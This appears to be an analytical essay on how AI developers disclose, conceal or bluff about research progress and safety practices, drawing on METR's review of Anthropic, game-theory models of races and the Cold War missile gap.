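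METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. That index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

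Outsiders would have had trouble detecting the speed-up in AI progress. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, but that the internal models rule out this interpretation. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

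However, hidden models may not explain the whole difference. When METR included models from all developers, it estimated an acceleration of only 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other developers go faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

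Rivals therefore learned roughly how fast Anthropic is moving, but much less about how it does so. The lack of detail protects Anthropic's methods and may slow competitors who would have copied them. It does little to discourage pursuit, because a company that can't copy anything still has reason to hurry when it learns that a rival has doubled its pace. The range, from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, is also wide enough to support very different reactions. After a year, a competitor still working at the old pace would be about four months' work behind at the low end and two years' work behind at the high end.

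Full access would not have settled the matter either. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration, probably the part a rival would most want to see.

The public and private versions of the August risk report also differ. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The two versions don't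 contradict each other, but a rival who read only the public one would have thought Anthropic was more clearly below a factor of 2 than Anthropic itself believed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, so outsiders waited almost four months for a second opinion on the state of the company in July. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public one that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather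 than on what it had observed from current models.

### Two statements from Google DeepMind

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own research, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*).

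In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has succeeded Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its own successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported the remarks in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both statements could be true. If advances are getting harder to find, AI may be doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress steady. Or the situation may have changed between October and late November. A company might also emphasize steady progress when discussing risk and rapid progress when discussing products. A rival would want to know which explanation is right, because a laboratory whose AI only offsets rising difficulty is much less of a threat than one whose progress has begun to accelerate.

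A rival also cannot reliably compare Anthropic and Google DeepMind from their reports, because the companies use different internal indices and METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. The evidence is consistent with Anthropic having accelerated more, but also with the companies measuring different things.

### Why public gaps can mislead

The most widely available figures on who is ahead compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

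These are gaps between released systems. To calculate the gap between laboratories, an observer has to add the time the closed developer kept its model in-house and subtract the time the open developer did the same. If the public gap is three months, and the closed developer waited six weeks while the open developer released its model immediately, the real gap is four and a half months. If both waited six weeks, the real gap is three months. The calculation leaves out any model that is never released, as may happen with Model 2.

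Changes in the public gap are just as ambiguous. If a closed developer spends two extra months on safety tests, the gap shrinks by two months even though its competitors have not sped up. A government that relied on the gap might decide that foreign laboratories were catching up and press its own to hurry, when one of its own had only delayed a release for testing. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are already slowing its releases.

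### A rumour about a mathematical proof

When rivals can't see each other's models, they may act on rumours. The clearest documented case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Whether their solutions can break down in three dimensions was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had worked together on related problems for almost a year when they made a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. Word began to spread, and OpenAI says that on 1 September it heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Inspired by the rumours and by "the step change in performance of our internal model", it set that model to work on every open Millennium problem. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium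 Prize Problem*, the model's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started, so OpenAI must have launched them within about a day of hearing the rumours.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) gives the number of agents as 10,000. The proof shows that the equations can develop a singularity, a point at which the solution breaks down. OpenAI checked the proof in the programming language Lean.

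The rumour seems to have been exaggerated, since Quanta Magazine counted six Millennium problems as unsolved until OpenAI's announcement, but it still prompted a large effort. As in the contest model of Bimpikis and colleagues, news of a rival's success suggested both that OpenAI was behind and that the task was possible. But OpenAI also had a new model to try out, so it might have made the attempt soon anyway. There is also no sign that it took less care in order to be quick. The episode shows how fast pursuit can begin when a company already has a capable model it isn't using, because OpenAI did not have to hire a team or train a model first.

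How the information travelled is in dispute. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it sent its first prompt after information about his work reached the company. He had put his drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, and says he got no answer when he asked again whether the company had trained the model on them. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI has denied all the allegations.

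OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal system. The company described this system as more capable than its GPT-6 Astra model, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. The announcement revealed the system's existence to rival laboratories and gave them a minimum estimate of what it could do.

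### What to infer from silence

Suppose laboratory A has heard nothing from laboratory B for months. B may have no advance to report, or it may be keeping one secret. Silence is evidence for whichever of these makes silence more likely, so A has to estimate how likely B would be to reveal an advance if it had one.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A starts by thinking there is a 30% chance that B has a hidden advance. If B does not have one, it has a 5% chance of making one each month. If it has one, it has a fixed chance each month of revealing it, either 25% (an open laboratory) or 3% (a secretive one). After each silent month, A updates its estimate:

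| Months of silence | B is open | B is secretive | A thinks either is equally likely at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 23% | 38% | 31% |
| 6 | 20% | 45% | 35% |
| 12 | 17% | 55% | 42% |

A can take reassurance from B's silence if B is open, but has reason for alarm if B is secretive. If the silence continues indefinitely, A's estimate of the chance that B has an unreleased advance settles at about 16% for an open laboratory. For a secretive one it rises towards certainty, because that laboratory makes advances faster than it reveals them. Silence is more worrying when AI speeds up research, because advances come faster, and when laboratories use models internally for longer, because they reveal advances more slowly.

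In the last column, A should also raise its estimate that B is secretive from 50% to about 65%, because a year of silence is much more likely from a secretive laboratory.

These beliefs can change how much care A takes. In the earlier example of two laboratories, A did better to be hasty once it thought there was more than about a 53% chance that B was level with it. If a hidden advance would bring B level and A knows that B is secretive, A's estimate passes that point after 11 months. A then starts cutting corners, even though it has seen no new evidence and B may not have built anything.

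A sudden silence is more informative than a habitual one. Suppose B has always published monthly and then stops. If 60% of laboratories with a major advance would go quiet, but only 20% of those without one, A's estimate of the probability that B has made a major advance should rise from 30% to 56%. Bostrom described this effect, in which trying to hide an idea makes it look valuable.

How much a lack of public reports reveals also depends on how many people could have made them. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found the evidence inadequate but agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. One of its reasons was that nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. That is reasonable for a released model, because many users would have had the chance to notice. A lack of reports about an internal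 model would be much weaker evidence, since only the developer's staff could make them. The review also found a small example of a missing response being misread, in which Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no".

So far B's chance of speaking has been fixed, but a laboratory can decide whether to speak based on what it has to lose. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn the public if it finds a dangerous capability. In the model, advanced projects find such capabilities more often. A warning may lead a rival to speed up, which hurts an advanced laboratory more because it has a valuable lead to protect. In one of the paper's numerical examples, 18% of advanced laboratories that find a dangerous capability report it, compared with 28% of the others.

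The rival in that example starts with a 22% estimate that the laboratory is advanced. If laboratories reported every dangerous finding, silence would lower the estimate to 10%. Because they report so few, silence lowers it only to 20%. If the rival learned from a leak that the laboratory had made a dangerous finding, continued silence would instead raise the estimate, from 70% to 73%.

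## Hiding, announcing and bluffing about progress

A laboratory that has made an advance can keep quiet about it, prove it, bet money on it or talk about it without proof, and a laboratory without an advance can pretend to have one. Suppose laboratory B wants to know whether laboratory A has a model that can do a month's research without help.

| Term | What A does | Could A do this without the model? |
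|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Says nothing and stops its staff from talking | Yes, silence looks the same either way |
| Verifiable disclosure | Lets an outside evaluator test the model and publish the results | No |
| Costly signal | Signs a data-centre contract that will pay off only if the model works | Yes, but it would lose money |
| Cheap talk | Has an executive say that internal progress is remarkable | Yes, at no cost |
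| Bluff | Has no such model but hints that it does | Yes, by definition |

B can believe a verifiable disclosure even if it thinks A is dishonest. Costly signals are convincing only if A would lose a lot by faking them. Cheap talk is convincing only if A has no reason to mislead B, which is seldom true in a race. Most bluffs use cheap talk, though a rich laboratory could also fake a costly signal.

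Kocourek (2021) points out in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* that a firm can often prove a breakthrough without revealing how it works, as Samsung did with a video of its folding phone, but that it has no credible way to show it has not made one. A laboratory that is behind may therefore be unable to reassure a nervous rival, even if it tells the truth.

### When silence gives a firm away

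Economists use an argument called unravelling to explain why a firm with verifiable evidence can't gain by hiding it. Suppose that laboratories' capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each laboratory can prove its capability for free and wants to look strong. If they all stay silent, rivals will assume that each is at 50, the average. Any laboratory above 50 then gains by disclosing. Once those laboratories have disclosed, the silent ones average 25, so any laboratory above 25 gains by disclosing too. This continues until rivals take silence as a sign of extreme weakness.

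The argument fails if rivals don't know whether a laboratory has any evidence. Suppose that only half of the laboratories have test results. A laboratory with poor results can then pass for one with none. In equilibrium, laboratories with results below about 41 stay silent, and rivals who hear nothing lower their estimate only from 50 to about 41.

It also fails if a firm does not want to look strong. In the contest model of Kovenock and colleagues, a firm always does worse by revealing its strength on its own initiative.

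Disclosure may also give rivals technical help. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models a leader that has finished the first stage of a project and a follower that has not. Publishing the results shows that the leader is committed to the project, which may persuade the follower to quit, but the follower can also use the results to improve its own project.

Gill finds that a leader may publish promising results but keep very good ones secret, because followers can learn more from very good results and so are less likely to quit. Suppose that results range from 0 to 1, the second stage costs 0.45, and each firm keeps 60% of its product's value if both finish. A follower that is sure the leader will continue should then quit if its own results are below 0.5. If followers can close half the gap between their results and any better ones the leader publishes,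 publishing results of 0.6 drives out followers with results below 0.4, but publishing results of 0.9 drives out only those with results below 0.1.

When competition for customers is strong, the leader in Gill's model never needs to publish. The follower assumes that a silent leader is continuing with the project, so the leader's silence already discourages the follower.

Evidence from industry suggests that competition affects what firms disclose. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, a study of drug companies, finds that the approval of a competitor's drug makes a firm 13% less likely to report its own clinical trial results. In *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025) predict that a leader will say nothing about a new invention when its rival's research is very similar to its own. Evidence from company press releases supports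 their model's main predictions. Leading AI developers work on similar systems, so the model suggests that they will be secretive.

### Revealing a breakthrough to discourage a rival

Kocourek asks when a firm would announce progress even if nobody could copy it. Two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and each decides from moment to moment how hard to work. The outcome depends on the difficulty of the research, which Kocourek measures as the cost of effort times the firms' impatience, divided by the value of the patent.

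News of a rival's breakthrough makes a firm work less hard if it has not made one itself, and harder if it has. With a difficulty of 0.1 and all progress public, the model's equations imply that a firm with no breakthrough works 29% less hard if its rival has made one than if neither has. A firm that has made its first breakthrough works 48% harder if its rival has too, because the two are level and either could win at any moment.

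A firm that has made a breakthrough wants to reveal it to a rival that is behind, but not to one that is level, and it can't see which it faces. If the research is hard, the rival is probably behind and will stay there for some time. Kocourek finds by computer that firms reveal a breakthrough immediately when the difficulty is above about 0.17 and never reveal one when it is below about 0.11. In between, a firm may delay in the hope that its rival will reveal a breakthrough first. Once one firm has revealed a breakthrough, the other never does, because the news would only make its rival work harder.

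A bigger prize makes firms more secretive in this model. Doubling the value of the patent halves the difficulty, say from 0.2 to 0.1, and firms that would have revealed everything immediately then reveal nothing. If the same is true of AI, firms racing for something extremely valuable will make few announcements meant to discourage rivals.

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) gives another reason for secrecy. In its model, firms can develop a product with an old method or first look for a faster one. Suppose that, on average, developing the product takes ten years with the old method, while the new method takes five years to find and two more to develop the product. Both firms start by looking for the new method. If one finds it and its rival hears the news, the rival has a 14% chance of winning if it keeps looking and a 17% chance if it switches to the old method,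 so it switches. The news improves the rival's chances even though it doesn't reveal how the new method works.

A firm that patents the new method can charge its rival for using it, but the rival will pay less if it has a better alternative. Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal the discovery when the prize is very large and the law strongly protects firms that were using a technology before someone else patented it. Without that protection, secrecy is risky, because a rival could make the same discovery, patent it and shut the first firm out.

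### Secrecy and the fear of coming second

A firm's knowledge of its rival can also affect how long it spends on an invention. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's *Preemption Games with Private Information* (2011), two firms keep improving their inventions and each decides when to patent. The first to patent does better. If they can see each other's progress, each worries that the other is about to patent and plans to go slightly earlier, which pushes both to patent sooner. When progress is secret, neither knows how close the other is to patenting, so both wait longer. Each firm's fear of being beaten still grows over time, so it becomes willing to patent a less developed invention.

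This fear can reduce the value of inventions to society. Hopenhayn and Squintani's *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (2016) fits a related model to the American seed industry of the late 1980s. It estimates that the best research period would have been 43% longer than the actual one, and that the inventions firms patented were worth only 62% as much to society as they could have been.

If the same reasoning applied to AI, with release in place of patenting, developers that could see each other's progress would do less work on their models before releasing them. That agrees with the 2013 finding about public information, but for a different reason. However, the patent models don't include the possibility of disaster, and a firm that waits longer may use the extra time to make its invention more powerful rather than safer.

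### When a lead deters and when it provokes

Together, these models suggest that news of a lead deters a rival if the lead looks unbeatable and provokes it if the lead looks contestable. Ding states the condition in terms of what the rival gains by investing early, which the news raises if the rival could still catch up and lowers if it could not.

The logistic formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues shows how sharp the difference can be. Suppose that decisiveness, *m*, is 2 and that B can gain one point by hurrying while A keeps its planned pace:

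| B's position | B's chance of winning at its planned pace | If B hurries | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points ahead | 98% | 99.8% | 2 |
| Level | 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 1 point behind | 12% | 50% | 38 |
| 3 points behind | 0.2% | 2% | 2 |

If hurrying costs B a tenth of the prize's value, B hurries only in the two middle rows. So if B thought it was two points ahead, a boast that convinces it that it is one point behind will make it hurry. But if B thought the two were level, a boast that convinces it that it is three points behind will make it stop hurrying.

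If the prize were ten times as valuable and the cost of hurrying stayed the same, B would hurry in all four rows. Luck also makes a lead look more beatable. When *m* is 1, hurrying gains a rival three points behind about 7 points instead of 2. Deterrence should therefore be weakest when the prize is enormous and the outcome is uncertain, which is how many developers see the race to build advanced AI.

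Drug companies seem to respond to strong and weak rivals roughly as the rule predicts. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, finds that a firm invests less in treatments for the same area of medicine when a strong rival discloses that it has started an early clinical trial, and more when a weak rival does.

Ding cites two 2026 papers on revealing progress. In the first, by Shao and others, firms disclose a milestone when doing so deters rivals more than it encourages them by showing that the technology is possible. The second, by Kocourek and Kováč, is about when revealing progress makes a rival stop its research.

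A boast that makes a rival quit the race removes a source of danger, but a rival that is discouraged and keeps racing may take less care, as laggards do in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

### Why a state may prefer doubt

A state may also want its rivals to stay unsure. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power deciding whether to attack a small one that may have built advanced weapons. The big power's leader may be a hawk, who would attack in any case; a dove, who never would; or an opportunist, who would attack an unarmed country but usually not an armed one.

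Suppose that an opportunist gains 2 by attacking an unarmed country and loses 8 by attacking an armed one. It attacks only if it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that the country is armed, so a 25% chance protects the country as well as certainty would.

If inspectors always revealed the truth, only real weapons would protect the small power, so it would have a strong reason to build them. Doubt about whether it has weapons gives it some protection without them. Baliga and Sjöström show that this may make the small power so much less likely to arm that even the big power is better off not knowing. They assume inspections are cheap and perfectly accurate, so the result does not come from faulty inspections.

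A small power that has weapons may have reason to hide them, even though the unravelling argument implies that it should reveal them. Inspectors can find the weapons but can't tell what the country's leader intends to do with them. If there is a small chance that the leader would share weapons with terrorists, the big power might take a revealed arsenal as a sign of such a leader and attack.

Doubt can also lead to serious mistakes, because some opportunists will attack a country that turns out to be armed. The big power can use cheap talk to influence how much it learns. In one equilibrium, opportunists demand inspections, while hawks and doves, who don't need the information, send a conciliatory message so that the small power has less reason to arm.

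Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. An American-led coalition invaded anyway in 2003. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) considers a state with two adversaries, one inclined to attack if the state is weak and the other inclined to strike first if the state is becoming strong. Under some conditions, the state's best choice is to keep both unsure of its strength.

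A laggard in a technology race that hopes to avoid competing by keeping a rival in doubt about its progress may instead prompt that rival to speed up. The big power in Baliga and Sjöström's model can't respond this way, because it is already armed and can only attack or hold back.

### The missile gap

In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted falsely about mass-produced Soviet missiles. The launch of Sputnik made the boast more believable because it proved that Soviet rockets could reach orbit, though not that Soviet factories could build them in large numbers.

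American intelligence agencies then had to estimate the number of intercontinental missiles that the Soviet Union had ready to launch. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a top-secret memorandum from that May, lists the forecasts that different agencies had made the year before. The table compares them with the later estimates and the actual number:

| Source | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
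|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, earlier in 1961 | 50 to 100 | |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | |
| Actual number, 1961 | 4 | |

The September figure comes from the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), which attributes the "sharp downward revision" to new information. The revised range was still too high.

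Boasts were only one cause of the error. Analysts had also assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy its first type of intercontinental missile at a fairly steady pace, according to a 1961 memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. In a report that June, the CIA (1961) devoted about one page to Soviet statements, after longer sections on missile tests and possible launch sites. The agencies' estimates for mid-1961 also differed by a factor of four, though all the agencies had heard the same boasts. Khrushchev's claims probably mattered mainly because American analysts had too little evidence to refute them.

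The bluff did not persuade the United States to give up. The supposed gap became an issue in the 1960 presidential election, in which John F. Kennedy promised to close it, and by 1967 the country had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles. The rule about leads would predict this response, because a richer country could expect to overtake a lead in missile numbers by building more.

The bluff does not explain the whole build-up, because all 1,054 of those missiles entered service after the September 1961 estimate, by which time American officials knew that they were not behind. Programmes that a bluff helped to start may continue after it is exposed.

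The Soviet Union then built the large force that Khrushchev had pretended to have. American analysts had overestimated the Soviet force when it barely existed, but they underestimated this larger one. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American forecasts in the 1960s did not account for the sacrifices that Soviet leaders would make to match or exceed American missile deployments.

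### How AI developers have announced progress

Technology companies often announce unfinished products. Gill cites a study of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 60% reached the market at least six months after the announcement, and 22% at least a year after. The industry calls a product vaporware if the firm announces it with a launch date that it intends to miss. An early date can scare off competitors by suggesting that the firm's development costs are low.

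OpenAI previewed its o3 model in December 2024, about four months before releasing it, and said it could score more than 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The released model scored about 10% when the research group Epoch AI tested it. Both figures could be accurate, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model with a lot of computing power. But a rival that relied on OpenAI's figure would have expected a stronger product than the one customers received.

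Some claims of progress have been wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, replied that the model had found already published solutions that he had not known about. Weil deleted the post. Outsiders could correct this claim quickly because the problems and the papers were public, but they could not have done the same for a claim about what an unreleased model does inside a company.

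OpenAI's September 2026 announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations was much closer to verifiable disclosure, because a computer had checked the proof. The check shows that the result is correct, but not how much the system relied on other people's work, which is the part in dispute.

Statements to investors are stronger evidence than cheap talk but weaker than proof, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Anthropic's S-1 statement about meeting its threshold for faster progress is therefore more informative than the same statement would have been in an interview. Koray Kavukcuoglu's remark about recursive self-improvement at Google DeepMind was cheap talk, because he made it in an interview and rivals had no way to check it, though it could still be true.

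Rivals may dismiss an announcement even when it contains evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview along with a warning about the model's hacking abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the presentation "fear-based marketing", according to Ding.

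## Disclosing safety practices compared with disclosing capabilities

When Anthropic published its warning about Claude Mythos Preview, rivals learned that the company was taking precautions and had a very strong model. A developer that wants to calm a race would prefer to reveal only its precautions, but whether it can do so depends on what it discloses.

### Four kinds of disclosure

| Disclosure | Example | What a rival can do with it |
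|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | A technique for detecting when a model is lying | Copy it |
| Safety conduct | Proof that a developer held a model back for two months of extra tests | Judge how careful the developer is |
| Test results | How well a model can hack, and how often it refuses to | Judge both care and strength |
| Capabilities | Evidence of how much research a model can do without help | Judge who is ahead |

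People often use "safety information" to mean both safety methods and evidence of a developer's conduct, but a rival uses the two differently. A rival can benefit from a method even if the developer that invented it never uses it. Evidence of the developer's conduct doesn't help the rival build a safer model, and matters only if it changes how the rival behaves.

Bostrom drew similar distinctions in 2017 between openness about science and code, about safety techniques, about capabilities, and about goals. His main objection to sharing science and code is that it makes competitors more equal, which is different from telling them how equal they already are. If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ only in computing power and data. If a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is finished, a developer with a year's lead can add it and still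 be first, but one with a month's lead can't. A close race also rules out safeguards that make a system much slower.

This objection is weaker for research published early, which will probably have spread anyway by the time the race is decided. A developer could therefore publish now and stop later. But Bostrom points out that if it can stop whenever it likes, its openness does not credibly commit it to sharing the benefits of advanced AI.

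He considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He suggests that outsiders may help more with safety than with capability, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about how well it works. Openness about capabilities might make a race closer, but it would also help society prepare and help a government decide when to take over a leading project. Openness about goals could reduce hostility, because a competitor that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to rush.

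### Who should get a safety method

In the race models, safety slows states down, and a better method would let them lose less speed. For two equally strong states that know each other's strength, with an enmity of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 10, the risk of disaster is 78%. The risk falls to 65% if one of them has a method that halves the speed lost to safety, and to 56% if it shares the method.

When one state is ahead, the result depends on who has the method and on whether the loser can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine the danger from losers in an extension of their model. They call it safety sharing, but what the states share is responsibility for the outcome, not knowledge. Overall safety becomes

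γ × (winner's safety level) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety level),

where γ lies between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 1 only the winner's care counts, as in the basic model, and at γ = 0.5 both count equally.

Counting the loser's care raises the risk because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care. Weaker states have more reason to be careful, since their choices now matter even if they lose, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this effect is smaller. When no state knows any state's capability, the safety level is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*). In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and no luck, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 raises the risk from 20% to 56%.

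In their forum summary, they conclude that if losers can cause a disaster, policymakers should pay more attention to the strongest competitors, "for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader". They did not model shared knowledge, but it is easy to add to their equations for public information. The table gives the risk when enmity is 0.9, decisiveness is 10, the leader is 0.3 points ahead and the method again halves the speed lost to safety:

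| Who has the method | Only the winner's care counts | Both count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68% | 86% |
| Laggard only | 64% | 80% |
| Leader only | 34% | 73% |
| Both | 35% | 73% |

The leader is the better recipient in both columns, so the advice holds even if losers pose no danger. Helping the leader reduces the risk most when only the winner's care affects that risk.

The table also suggests a limit to Bostrom's view that openness about safety techniques is always good. If the leader already has the method, giving it to the laggard does almost nothing in this example. When only the winner's care counts, the laggard becomes more careful but also faster, and the leader responds by cutting its safety level from 0.81 to 0.76. Sharing does little harm here, but it helps much more when the states are level. A leader is also likely to be the hardest competitor to help, because its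 rivals may not want to make its lead more comfortable.

### How a rival responds to visible care

Evidence of conduct can make a rival more or less careful. In the earlier example of laboratories A and B, a hasty winner's technology works only 70% of the time. Suppose haste also costs A a fifth of the prize's value, perhaps for extra computing power.

If the two are level, A's chances of winning are the same as before. If A is behind, it wins 10% of the time when both make the same choice, 50% when only A is hasty, and about 1% when only B is. The table shows A's chance of a safe win in percentage points, minus 20 points if it is hasty:

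| A's position and choice | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Level, careful | 50 | 10 |
| Level, hasty | 43 | 15 |
| Behind, careful | 10 | 1 |
| Behind, hasty | 15 | −13 |

Suppose B is careful, but A thinks there is only a 30% chance of that. If A is level with B, it will be hasty, because it expects B to be hasty. If B proves that it is careful, A will be careful too, and the risk of disaster falls from 27% to zero. If A is behind, it will be careful, because it doesn't expect to catch a hasty rival even by being hasty itself. If B then proves that it is careful, A learns that it can catch up by being hasty, and the risk rises from zero to 15%.

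A's possible responses to seeing that B is careful depend on the penalty for hurrying. Before that penalty is subtracted, A gains 13 points by hurrying if it is level with a careful B, and 25 points if it is behind. Seeing that B is careful therefore reassures A when they are level only if the penalty is more than 13 points, and tempts A to hurry when it is behind only if the penalty is less than 25. If there were no penalty, A would hurry in every case and B's disclosure would make no difference.

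A must also believe that B will stay careful. The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues has no separate penalty for hurrying, and a state in it never responds to a more careful rival by becoming less careful. But it may still choose a lower safety level than its rival. At an enmity of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 10, a state evenly matched with a fully careful rival does best with a safety level of 0.82, which gives it an 86% chance of winning. If the two keep adjusting to each other, both end up at 0.22. When decisiveness is 1, the best response to full safety is full safety, so neither state starts cutting safety.

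### Why care is hard to show without showing strength

A developer's safety practices can reveal its capability even if it says nothing about its models. In the 2013 model, when each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams choose higher safety levels, so a rival that learned a team's safety level could work out its capability. The exception is full safety, which every team above a certain capability chooses, so the rival would learn only that the team is above that threshold.

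Real developers also take precautions for other reasons, including the law and the views of their staff, so precautions are a less exact sign of strength. If the law required the same precautions of every developer, they would reveal nothing about strength. But when a developer volunteers for two months of extra tests, its rivals may reasonably suspect that it thinks it can spare the time.

Developers' own documents mix the two kinds of information even more. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. The opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, contains all four kinds of disclosure.

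Some passages in the Opus 5.5 system card mainly show Anthropic's care about safety, while others mainly show the model's strength. Anthropic applied the same expanded biological safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. It also reported unflattering results. For example, when tested as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The capability results were strong. Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on many tests, and it did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in the card.

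The safety argument depends on the passages that disclose both safety practices and capabilities. Anthropic treated the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, partly because it still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out the higher rating for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic judged the model to be at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in AI research but far from able to replace the company's researchers. It also found no sustained doubling of the company's pace of development due to AI.

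Anthropic could not easily leave these passages out. If a developer argues that a model is safe because it is too weak to do something dangerous, the evidence for safety is also evidence about capability. The statement about pace gave rivals a fairly informative upper bound, since Anthropic's confidential estimate in August was just below a doubling. Even a description of safeguards can reveal information. Anthropic explained that it had chosen a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) because of Opus 5.5's capabilities.

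A developer can reveal less by publishing categories instead of scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers capabilities, safeguards and internal use. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement and the related model GPT-6.2 Sol as below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Rivals learn from the rating that Astra has crossed a threshold, but not by how much.

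Safety practices are easier to disclose without revealing capabilities when the argument for safety rests on safeguards. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its release. An early variant with some safeguards switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also describes the model as highly capable on biology benchmarks, but SecureBio could have reported the problem and the fix without that finding.

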